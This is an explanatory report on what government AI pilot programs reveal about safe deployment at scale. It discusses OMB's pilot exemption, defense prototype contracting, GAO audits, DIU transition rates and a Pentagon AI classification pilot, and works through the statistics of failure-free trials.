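# What Government AI Pilot Programs Can and Cannot Reveal About Safe Deployment at Scale

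## What a pilot is and what it is asked to prove

A government artificial intelligence (AI) pilot program is a limited trial in which public employees or soldiers use an AI system on real work so their agency can decide whether to adopt it widely. The systems range from office chatbots to software that analyzes images for reconnaissance units. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

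Officials can learn many things from a pilot, such as what a tool costs, how much time it saves and whether staff like it. They also often treat a good result as evidence that the tool will be safe once a whole department or armed force uses it. The strength of that inference depends on how closely the pilot resembles the later use. Researchers use the term *external validity* for the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another, and even an honest, well-measured pilot can have little of it.

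### From demonstration to fielding

The terms for a system's early stages imply different amounts of evidence. The stages differ in who operates the system, what work they use it for, and which decision comes next.

| Stage | Who uses the system | On what work | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Usually the developer's staff | A prepared task | Whether to pay for development or a trial |
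| Prototype | Engineers, sometimes selected users | Mostly test tasks | Whether the design works well enough to try out or produce |
| Pilot | Real users, in small numbers | Real work, for a limited time | Whether to widen use |
| Operational test | Typical military users, under independent testers | Realistic missions against a simulated enemy | Whether the system is fit for its military role |
| Fielding | The units or offices that do the work | Ordinary operations | Whether to keep, change or withdraw the system |

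*Transition* is the move from a pilot or prototype to a production contract or a permanently funded program, which the Pentagon calls a program of record. For prototypes of weapon components, the U.S. Code requires a plan for transition once a project achieves its technical goals.

Official labels do not follow these lines neatly. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sorts civilian uses into pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. Defense law has no separate category for pilots. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* counts "a pilot" of commercial technology as one kind of prototype project. The Pentagon's "rapid prototyping" route can even end with a service giving its troops the product as an interim solution, so soldiers may rely on something officially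 called a prototype for real work.

### The contracts behind defense pilots

The Pentagon pays for many of its prototypes and pilots through *other transaction agreements*. These fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases, so the two sides negotiate their terms from scratch. Congress first allowed them for research in 1989 and later extended them to prototypes and production. They attract companies that avoid government work because of its special accounting rules, slow awards and claims on intellectual property. The department committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made such agreements the default for programs on the department's software acquisition route. That July, GAO reports, the department signed agreements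 capped at $200 million each with four leading AI companies. GAO also warns that the flexibility of these agreements risks reducing accountability and transparency.

A finished prototype can lead straight to a large purchase. If companies competed for the original agreement and the project was "successfully completed", the department may award them the production contract without a new competition. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Prototype Other Transactions*, an official may declare success in writing if the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the success metrics in the agreement, or produced a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies production. None of these criteria mentions safety, though the parties may write safety measures into the metrics. The official may also declare success for one part of a project while other parts remain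 unfinished. This standard may be reasonable for purchasing, but meeting it does not establish that thousands of people can use the system safely.

A production agreement does not guarantee that production will go as planned. Microsoft received a ten-year agreement worth up to $21.9 billion to produce the Army's augmented-reality headset, but hardware and software problems then delayed the program. By 2025, according to GAO, the Army had cut the program back and was planning to pay for a prototype of a new version. The Defense Department cannot tell from its own data how typical this is or how many prototypes reached production, because it does not systematically track the standard production contracts that grow out of prototype agreements.

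### Failure modes, misuse and distribution shift

A *failure mode* is a particular way that a system, together with its users and data, produces a harmful or wrong result. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, bought software to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. One failure mode of such a tool would be that it misses a veteran who writes about despair indirectly and the office has no routine for reading unflagged answers.

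*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a system for a forbidden or harmful purpose, whether by its own users or by outsiders. An employee who uses face-matching software to look up a former partner is misusing it, even if every match is correct, so a pilot's accuracy figures don't measure this risk. Misuse is also less likely during a pilot, because participants are usually few and known to their managers, and outsiders have little reason to attack a system that doesn't yet protect anything valuable.

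*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or conditions on which developers built and tested a system and those it encounters in use. Suppose engineers train a damage-assessment tool on photographs of towns after hurricanes, and an emergency agency uses it on towns after wildfires. Burned houses look different from flooded ones, so the error rate may rise without any alert to users. Shift is a common reason why failure modes that were rare in a trial become frequent afterwards, though it is not itself a harm.

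### The inference from pilot to scale

"It worked in the pilot, so it will be safe at scale" assumes that five things stay the same: the users, the inputs, the version of the system, the supervision and the amount of use. A little arithmetic shows where each one enters. Let p(x) be the share of cases of kind x, and r(x) the probability that the system and the people around it produce a harmful result in such a case. The overall failure rate is

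R = Σ p(x) · r(x),

summed over all kinds of case, and the expected number of failures in N cases is N · R. A pilot estimates R for its own mix of cases and its own working arrangements.

A tool might fail in 1% of routine cases and 10% of unusual ones. If unusual cases make up 5% of the pilot, the overall failure rate is 1.45%, or 29 failures in 2,000 cases. If they make up 30% of the work after a national rollout, the same tool fails in 3.7% of cases, or 74,000 times in two million. A new version or weaker supervision would also change r(x), the failure rate for each type of case, and the pilot's figures would then describe a different arrangement from the one in use.

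The assumption about inputs is the one engineers can most readily test before fielding, by running the system on data from other places, seasons or equipment and comparing the results. Operational testing does something similar with whole missions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as performance across varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. A pilot in one setting mainly provides evidence of reliability in that setting.

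Pilots tend to start with people who are willing to take part, so the users change when a system is deployed more widely. Trials among government staff provide evidence about this change when they record who took part and how they used the tool. Public programs that governments piloted and then ran at full scale show what happened when ordinary offices took over from the first enthusiasts. Red-team exercises replace cooperative users with testers who deliberately try to make a system fail or do what it should not.

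The assumption that the model version will stay the same is the one most likely to fail without anyone intending it, because commercial developers update their models continually. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, defines a "significant modification" as a change that alters a system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, including a significant change in the context or scope of use. Expansion from a pilot to a whole department can therefore qualify even if the software stays the same. Only monitoring after deployment can catch such changes as they happen.

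Supervision usually weakens as use spreads, because the specialists who watched 50 users cannot watch 50,000. Contracts can also limit it. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they had bought a planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, and that the contract did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Accident inquiries and the record of fielded systems are the best evidence on supervision, since they show what operators did under ordinary pressure.

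For the amount of use, statistics can set an upper limit on how often a failure could occur when a trial of a given size recorded none. That calculation assumes that each case is independent of the others. When many copies of a system interact, or act on the same market or airspace, the volume of use can itself cause failures that no single copy would show, and only studies of systems operating together can provide evidence about those failures. Audits come first, because they establish whether a pilot's design and records were good enough for anyone to check the five assumptions.

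### The pilot exemption in M-25-21

OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued on April 3, 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer from outside the development team must examine the assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. Agencies must also monitor the system in use, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. They must offer people affected by its decisions human review and, when appropriate, an appeal, and give users and the public a way to submit feedback. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

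Pilots are exempt from these practices on four conditions:

1. The program is of limited scale and duration.
2. The agency's Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

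The exemption sets no limit on scale or duration, and its fourth condition makes a list of duties a matter of judgment. It also requires less of agencies than a waiver, the memorandum's other way to excuse them from a practice. To waive a practice, the Chief AI Officer must write a risk assessment specific to the system, renew the waiver yearly and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, which Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* identifies as an addition to the Biden-era process. The pilot exemption requires none of this. Civilian agencies must list pilots in their AI inventories, but OMB's reporting guidance requires them to answer questions about testing, monitoring and fail-safes only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so a citizen can learn that a pilot exists without learning whether anyone tested the system first.

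Some uses need no exemption because officials place them outside the high-impact category. M-25-21 presumes AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening. But in August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

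The memorandum covers the Department of Defense, so a Pentagon pilot of a hiring tool on an ordinary administrative system can use the exemption. It does not cover AI that is part of a *national security system*, a legal category that includes intelligence, command of forces and weapons. The intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, and the Department of Defense does not have to inventory its AI uses, so outsiders cannot count even the defense pilots that the memorandum covers.

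National security systems had their own AI rules from October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a framework that identified prohibited and high-impact uses and set minimum standards for assessing risk. On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, which rescinded the memorandum behind that framework and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy for AI in these systems within 90 days, which was to be as consistent with rules such as M-25-21 as is appropriate. No public text of that policy was apparent by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether pilots of targeting or intelligence tools have a similar exemption.

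### What the exemption buys and what it costs

The argument for exempting pilots is that agencies need to learn cheaply and early. An impact assessment must describe the expected benefit, the fitness of the data and the likely effects on the public, and an agency that has never tried a tool can only guess at much of this. Independent reviews and appeal procedures are also expensive for software that the agency may drop after two months. Delay is a further problem. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that ordinary contracts can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer new. The full practices apply once a high-impact pilot becomes a deployed system, so the exemption only postpones the checks.

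These are good reasons for small trials of tools that can do little damage. They are weaker for high-impact AI, the only kind for which the exemption matters. A small pilot limits how many people a bad system can harm, but wrongly losing a benefit does a person as much harm in a pilot as it would later. Protecting people in these pilots therefore depends heavily on the Chief AI Officer's certification. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) recasts Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", while also giving them the task of mitigating risks from higher-impact uses.

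A pilot may run under different safeguards from the fielded system, so its results can overstate or understate the harm the fielded system would cause. A pilot without an appeal process may produce harms that the fielded system would correct. If nobody monitors the pilot, harms may go unrecorded, and the lack of reported harm will then look like evidence of safety. Letting people opt out protects them but also skews the results, because those who distrust the tool or have complicated cases may be the most likely to decline, and a compulsory system would later have to serve them.

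## Audits of how defense pilots are designed, measured and moved into production

Auditors review a pilot's plans, contracts and records to find out what officials set out to learn, which data they collected and how they used the results. A pilot cannot support a decision to expand if nobody defined success or counted errors, even if the system works well. GAO has a standard for these reviews and has applied it to Defense Department pilots. The two scored pilots described below did not involve AI, but they show how the department prepares to learn from a trial.

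### GAO's five practices

A pilot should produce the information officials need to decide whether to expand, change or end a program. GAO's *DOD Contracting* (2025) lists five practices that make this possible. Objectives come first because they determine which data an agency must collect. The table shows the practices and how GAO scored a Pentagon pilot for employee-owned contractors.

| Practice | What GAO expects of the agency | Employee-ownership pilot |
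|---|---|---|
| Measurable objectives | Turn broad aims into specific questions that data can answer | Partly met: broad aims, nothing measurable |
| Assessment method | Specify the data, their sources and timing, and a comparison with other efforts | Partly met: questionnaires, but no method for judging the program |
| Evaluation plan | Plan how to track the pilot and decide whether, how and when to adopt it | Not met: no plan |
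| Scalability | Know the population that a wider program would serve and judge whether the design can grow | Not met: no estimate of how many companies could take part |
| Two-way communication | Consult the people involved at every stage, from design to assessment | Partly met: some feedback, no plan for gathering more |

The practices let the agency choose a pilot's objectives, and none of them mentions safety. An office could test whether a chatbot saves each employee an hour a week, make a sound comparison, evaluate the results as planned, and meet the standard without counting the chatbot's wrong answers. A pilot yields evidence about safety only if someone makes safety one of its objectives, for example by measuring how often staff pass on the chatbot's mistakes.

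Scalability is the practice closest to external validity. An agency that knows the target population can begin to estimate p(x), the mix of cases a system will handle in wider use. But it can know that a tool will have 200,000 users without knowing what they will ask it to do.

### Missing evidence in earlier defense pilots

The employee-ownership pilot let the Defense Department award follow-on contracts without competition to companies wholly owned by their employees through a trust. The department awarded eight contracts worth over $450 million in total. Officials believed Congress wanted to encourage more companies to adopt this form of ownership, but they told GAO that progress would be hard to measure. They did not know how many companies could take part, although a nonprofit told GAO that it estimated there were about 470 fully employee-owned companies nationwide.

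The auditors also found an error that had not come up in the pilot's own feedback. Officials said that most contracting officers had reported no challenges, yet one of the eight contracts had gone to a company that did not qualify. Its chief operating officer had vouched for it by email. The auditors noticed that a federal database listed the company as a woman-owned small business, a status that requires direct ownership and so rules out ownership through a trust. User surveys in an AI pilot can miss errors in the same way, because staff who do not recognize a wrong answer will not report it.

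GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020), an earlier audit that bears more directly on safety, reviewed a three-year pilot that gave defense research centers faster access to sensitive data, including contractors' proprietary information. The department had set goals and specified what it wanted to know about each project, but it had not consistently collected that information for about a third of the projects and had no evaluation plan. The pilot was due to end in December 2020, and the department supplied a plan in March 2021.

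The department also wrote rules to protect the data but left some of them out of its agreements with the centers. Officials later asked whether any violations had occurred and heard of none. GAO closed its recommendation on enforcing the protections as "not implemented" because it could not verify that all of them had been in place. The lack of reported violations was therefore weak evidence that the data had been safe.

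GAO's *Defense Pilot Programs* (2003) examined two pilots, authorized for 1999 and 2000, that were meant to let military laboratories and test centers try new ways of working. Participants proposed 178 initiatives but carried out only four under the pilots' authority, one of which allowed laboratories to donate equipment directly to local schools. They carried out another 24 percent using other legal powers. The Defense Department had not given standard guidance on proposals or made clear who could approve them, and its lawyers advised that the pilots did not permit most of the proposed personnel changes. These were management reforms, so the result doesn't indicate how today's AI pilots perform, but it shows that a pilot can fail for administrative reasons before anyone has tested the idea behind it.

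### The Defense Innovation Unit's transition rate

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, works in six fields, including AI. It pays companies to build prototypes, mostly with money from the military organizations that want them. Those organizations can then buy the ones that succeed. DIU made 450 prototype awards from fiscal year 2016 through 2023, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), and reported that 51 percent of completed prototypes moved to production.

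The 51 percent figure is a share of projects with at least one completed prototype. A single project can include prototypes from several companies, so the share of individual prototypes that reached production may be lower. Sixty-two prototype agreements, about 14 percent of the 450 awarded, led to production awards, although some of the others were still in progress.

GAO found that DIU had no complete system for measuring its performance. Until 2023 the unit had five performance goals, but only two had consistent targets. One was to make an award within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal, though 85 percent of awards took longer than 90 days. The other was to finish a prototype within 12 to 24 months. The remaining goals concerned DIU's partners and their spending, the number of new or small suppliers, and the number of transitions. DIU set a target for transitions only in some years,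 so it could not tell whether it had achieved enough of them. None of the five goals concerned how reliably or safely the prototypes worked. In August 2023 DIU shifted its attention to the military's most critical needs, but more than a year later it had not set measurable goals for this work.

A transition rate measures adoption, which depends on much more than the quality of the technology. DIU officials told the auditors that a prototype may work while the office that wants it struggles to secure long-term funding. The rate also depends on when it is calculated. Two companies completed prototypes of a small undersea vehicle for the Navy in 2019, and one of them received a production contract in 2023. Anyone who calculated the rate in 2022 would have counted both as failures to transition, even though the technology was ready.

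A transition rate also leaves out the use of systems that are still prototypes. In a DIU project called Harmonious Rook, companies used AI and commercial data to detect deliberate disruption of satellite navigation. Officials told GAO in 2024 that three of the four prototypes were supplying data for operations in several organizations.

A high transition rate is not evidence of safety, and better safety testing can lower the rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that companies complete 100 prototypes, of which 20 have a serious hidden flaw. If funding and demand lead the military to buy half of the sound prototypes and half of the flawed ones, it buys 40 sound systems and 10 flawed ones. The transition rate is 50 percent, and 20 percent of the purchased systems are flawed, the same share as among the prototypes. If testers first find and reject half of the flawed prototypes, and the military buys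 half of the remaining prototypes of each kind, it buys 40 sound systems and five flawed ones. The transition rate falls to 45 percent, and the flawed share of purchased systems falls to 11 percent.

Soldiers who have used a prototype for months are unlikely to ask for more if it breaks every day, so purchasing decisions probably screen out frequent, obvious failures. Those decisions are a much weaker screen against rare failures, misuse and distribution shift, which prototype users may never encounter.

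### Replicator and the counting of drones

The Replicator initiative, which DIU helped run, instead measured success by the number of units delivered. In August 2023 Pentagon leaders set out to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also cites a former defense official who put deliveries in the hundreds.

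Even this simple measure left room for dispute. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that T.S. Allen, the project's former director, said the goal was on track when he left a few months earlier. Outsiders cannot check this because the exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). The newspaper also reported that supporters judged Replicator more broadly, by whether it had changed how the Pentagon buys and fields new technology. The Congressional Research Service has asked whether Congress receives enough information to oversee the initiative.

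Relevant measures of how the drones behave would include collisions or lost drones per thousand hours of operation, the share of missions completed under radio jamming, and the number of times an operator had to take over. The number of drones and the speed of purchasing do not measure performance, so an initiative could deliver every unit on time and still do badly on all of these. A count of deliveries helps to estimate N, the amount of use, but leaves the failure rate R unknown.

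### GAO's review of 13 AI purchases

GAO's April 2026 report examined 13 AI acquisitions in detail: four each from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three from Veterans Affairs and two from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. The auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. The acquisitions included office chatbots, facial comparison at airports, cybersecurity alerts and targeting software for combat vehicles. GAO chose them for variety, so the findings cannot be generalized to all federal AI.

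Officials from these agencies and the Department of Commerce described six common difficulties. Three affected whole agencies: too few technical experts, uncertain rights to data and intellectual property, and purchasing procedures too slow for AI. The other three affected individual programs: defining requirements, testing early and continuously, and understanding costs.

Several of these difficulties weaken the evidence a pilot can provide. Staff who worked on a system for assessing veterans' benefit claims said they lacked the expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said early contracts for Maven, a system that finds potential targets in imagery, lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for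 AI yet exist because the systems are so varied and complex. Each agency therefore has to decide for itself what a trial should measure, often without specialists to advise it.

Cost also depends on scale. One proposal for the Army's targeting software would have charged about $300,000 per vehicle each year. That price would have looked manageable in a trial on a handful of vehicles, but it came to more than $500 million annually across the fleet, and the Army rejected the proposal. If high running costs later lead an agency to cut monitoring or testing, the deployment becomes less safe.

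GAO chose the six areas by starting with difficulties that most of the five agencies had mentioned, then confirming that all five faced them. This method finds shared problems but does not rank them by danger, and it tends to leave out problems that only one agency has. Enemy attempts to deceive an AI system, for example, concern the Defense Department far more than an agency that manages office buildings.

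The main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases. OMB's guidance on buying AI, memorandum M-25-22, encourages agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository run by GSA. Officials said they were not prepared to do so because their departments' policies did not require them to collect lessons.

The Department of Veterans Affairs retired SoKat, its tool for detecting suicidal thinking, in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost. The trial helped the department avoid a poor purchase, but officials told GAO that they had not documented any lessons from it, even though the department has several other AI projects for suicide prevention. Those teams would benefit from knowing which warning signs the software missed, how many false alarms it raised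 and how officials compared it with the alternatives.

If agencies write up mainly the tools they keep, later readers will also underestimate how often AI falls short of expectations. By February 2026 agencies had retired three of the 13 acquisitions: SoKat and two tools at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Staff there had not recorded the weaknesses they found in one of the two, a model that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, even while they were still using it.

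All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require the collection of lessons learned. Under M-25-22, agencies that evaluate an AI system independently should use data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble, as closely as possible, the data the system will meet in use. This is useful in pilots because withholding the data prevents a vendor from tuning its product to the test, and using realistic data reduces the risk that a good score will hide a distribution shift.

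### The 2026 classification pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that will use AI to help decide which military information is secret. Within six months, the department is to begin a "small-scale deployment" of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). An original classification decision determines for the first time that information needs protection, and until now designated officials have made these decisions. Other staff follow them when they reuse the information, so a mistake in a central reference could spread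 to thousands of documents.

The Air Force told potential suppliers in August 2026 that the current manual process produces outdated guidance, many errors and frequent over-classification, and that it had a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Feinberg wrote that incorrect classifications trap vital data in separate systems and slow innovation. GAO's five practices help identify what the pilot would have to establish before ACME could take on its intended role.

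Feinberg's broad objectives, as reported by DefenseScoop, are to overhaul classification and reduce the dysfunction of the present system. DefenseScoop's account of the memo gives no error target or definition of success. A measurable objective would have to separate under-classification, which can expose a plan or capability to an enemy, from over-classification, which keeps information from people who need it, including allies. In a hypothetical trial on 10,000 pages, 500 of which contain secrets, one tool misses 50 of the secret pages and makes no other mistakes. Another finds every secret page but wrongly restricts 50 harmless ones. Both tools are 99.5 percent accurate, but the first would expose a tenth of the secret pages.

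Existing human decisions are a poor standard for assessing ACME if they contain as many errors as the Air Force believes, because a tool that matched them perfectly would reproduce those errors. A better method would be to have several experts independently classify a sample of documents, settle their disagreements, and then score both ACME and the current process against the result. This would be slow and expensive, but it would show whether ACME is more accurate than the officials or only faster.

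The memo, as reported, does not include an evaluation plan, though the department may have an unpublished one. Feinberg put the Air Force's top civilian official in charge of the pilot, so the service that developed the system will also oversee its trial. ACME handles classified information and is probably a national security system, so the outside review that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI would not apply. The pilot would then get an independent evaluation only if the department chose to have one or the newer rules for national security systems required it.

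The department can judge scalability better than it could with the employee-ownership pilot, because it knows roughly how much material it has. The standard for accuracy should be strict because the volume is so large. If ACME processed the whole paper backlog and under-classified one page in 10,000, it would expose 14,000 pages. A small trial would also need documents from different services and subjects, since a tool that handles aircraft maintenance records well may do badly with intelligence reports.

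Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that an adversary can sometimes piece together a secret from several items that look harmless on their own. This danger could grow faster than the number of released documents, because a thousand documents form about 500,000 possible pairs and a million form about 500 billion. Most pairs reveal nothing, but a pilot that checks each document separately would miss this problem, and a small pilot would give it few chances to appear.

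Two-way communication would involve the officials who now make these decisions, the staff who apply them, and the allies who might receive information sooner. Wallin warned that an adversary might obtain some of that information through partners with weaker cybersecurity. DefenseScoop describes a request for ideas from industry but no consultation with these other groups. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's question about which AI models the pilot would use, so outsiders cannot tell whether the version tested will be the version used later.

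Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed. By November 24, seven weeks after the order, a Federal News Network headline, *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), already described a rollout. A headline is weak evidence of the department's plans, but the difference between a pilot and a rollout matters because officials need enough time to learn from a trial's mistakes and, if necessary, stop it.

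### Where paper evidence runs out

An audit can show that a pilot lacked objectives, lost its data or had no plan for judging the results. Any of these faults undermines a claim that the pilot proved a system safe. A favorable audit gives only limited assurance that a system is safe, because a well-designed pilot with complete records may still have tested a dangerous system, or tested a sound one only in easy conditions. For its 2026 review, GAO read contracts and interviewed officials but did not run the AI systems itself. Its findings therefore cover how agencies bought and managed AI, not how often the systems fail.

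A naval test off California in the summer of 2025 produced evidence that procurement records rarely contain. During a demonstration of two autonomous boats from different companies, one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, the other boat struck it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn. DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, later paused one contract indefinitely, StratNews Global reported. A delivery count would have included both boats without showing the collision, and a transition rate would not have included either boat until someone decided whether to buy it.

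Auditors could learn more about what happened during a pilot by asking for incident reports, logs of human intervention and lists of software versions. These records would let them check whether officials had noticed failures and acted on them. Auditors could also check how many missions or decisions the pilot covered, because a log without failures means little if the system had few opportunities to fail.

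## What a pilot with no recorded failures proves about rare ones

A log without failures sets an upper limit on how often a system fails, and the limit depends mainly on how many tasks the log covers. Suppose an agency tries an AI tool on 5,000 tasks and records no harmful or wrong result. The tool may never fail, or it may fail once in 10,000 tasks, in which case a pilot of this size would still record no failures about 61% of the time. The agency cannot tell which is true. It can only rule out failure rates so high that a pilot without failures would have been unlikely.

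### The rule of three

As before, R is the failure rate. Let n be the number of tasks in the pilot. If the tasks are independent of one another, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − R)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%, so the highest remaining rate solves

(1 − R)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − R) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When R is small, ln(1 − R) almost equals −R, so

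R ≈ 3/n.

When a pilot of n tasks records no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For the pilot of 5,000 tasks, the bound is 0.06%. A tool with a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such pilots.

If the agency's wider rollout brought 17 million uses a day, the 0.06% bound would allow up to about 10,200 failures daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the agency would need about 3 million failure-free uses, or 600 pilots of this size, and there could still be up to 17 failures a day. Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on the type of failure, since an office can tolerate thousands of clumsy sentences a day but not thousands of missed suicide warnings.

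A single failure in the pilot would have raised the bound only to about 0.095%. Officials therefore have little statistical reason to prefer a perfect record to one with a single failure that they investigated properly.

The bound applies only to the version the agency tested. If the developer updates the model after 4,000 tasks, the final version has a record of 1,000 tasks and a bound of 0.3%. Repairs raise the same problem. The software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

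The mix of cases also matters. If unusual cases make up 5% of the pilot and 30% of the work after the rollout, as in the earlier example, the agency has seen only 250 unusual tasks. The upper bound on their failure rate is 1.2%, which would allow about 61,000 failures a day among unusual tasks alone after the rollout.

### Repeated use by the same people

The 5,000 tasks in a pilot usually come from fewer people, perhaps 50 employees doing 100 each. An analyst who summarizes the same kind of contract every day probably words the request much the same way each time, so a tool that handles the first contract will tend to handle the rest, and the analyst's hundredth task adds little information.

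Survey statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per user and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks by the same user. With 100 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Dividing 5,000 by 10.9 gives an effective sample of about 459 tasks, which raises the bound to about 0.65%. At 17 million uses a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean roughly 111,000 failures a day.

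The adjustment is approximate, because statisticians developed the design effect to describe how much an estimated average varies from sample to sample, and it fits a count of zero less well. A pilot with no failures also provides no estimate of ρ, because every outcome is the same. The agency has to use a value from a similar tool that sometimes failed, or try several values. A ρ of 0.01 would give a bound of about 0.12%, and a ρ of 1 would give about 6%, the same as if each employee had done a single task.

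Running the pilot for longer helps little. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the work to 200 tasks per person raises the effective sample only from 459 to 478, and it can never exceed 500 with 50 users. Spreading the original 5,000 tasks over 500 people, ten each, would raise it to about 2,630 and lower the bound to 0.11%. More users also make the group more varied, since 50 volunteers may well include nobody who wants to misuse the tool. The same reasoning applies when tasks share something other than a user, so 5,000 images from ten drone flights are closer to ten observations than their number suggests.

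### Failures that nobody notices

A log contains only the failures that someone noticed and wrote down. If staff catch a share d of the failures, a clean log limits only d · R, where R is the true failure rate, so the upper bound on R becomes 3/(d · n). An invented legal citation in a fluent memo is much easier to miss than a car crash, and even some crashes go unrecorded. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, US road-safety regulators estimate that 32% of crashes that injure someone are never reported to the police.

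The table applies both corrections to the same pilot.

| Assumption about the 5,000 clean tasks | Effective number of tasks | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed per day at 17 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, every failure noticed | 5,000 | 0.06% | 10,200 |
| 50 users, correlation of 0.1, every failure noticed | 459 | 0.65% | 111,000 |
| 50 users, correlation of 0.1, half of failures noticed | 229 | 1.3% | 222,000 |

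An agency can estimate d by planting known errors in the tool's output and counting how many the staff report, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. It can also have experts recheck a random sample. If they thoroughly recheck 500 independent tasks and find no errors, the bound is 0.6%. That is ten times higher than the bound from the raw log, but much better supported, because it doesn't depend on the original users noticing errors.

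Automated testing does not remove the problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast, cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible. More of the doubt is then about the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. If the oracle accepts an important kind of wrong answer, even ten million automated checks will not detect it.

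### Why testing alone cannot certify very low failure rates

Aviation engineers met these limits decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even this rate implies about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each airliner also has many critical systems.

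In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system meant to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years on average, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

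Repairing each bug and extrapolating the improvement still requires impractically long testing, because tests tend to expose the most frequent faults first and leave the rare ones behind. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A one-year trial of 50 copies would have about a 1% chance of exposing any particular fault of this kind. With 50,000 copies in service, users would encounter it about ten times a year.

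The calculation is less discouraging for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same standard in 16 days. Software that sorts archived documents is closer to this case than a flight controller is, because an agency can run old files through it at high speed. But someone still has to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing it.

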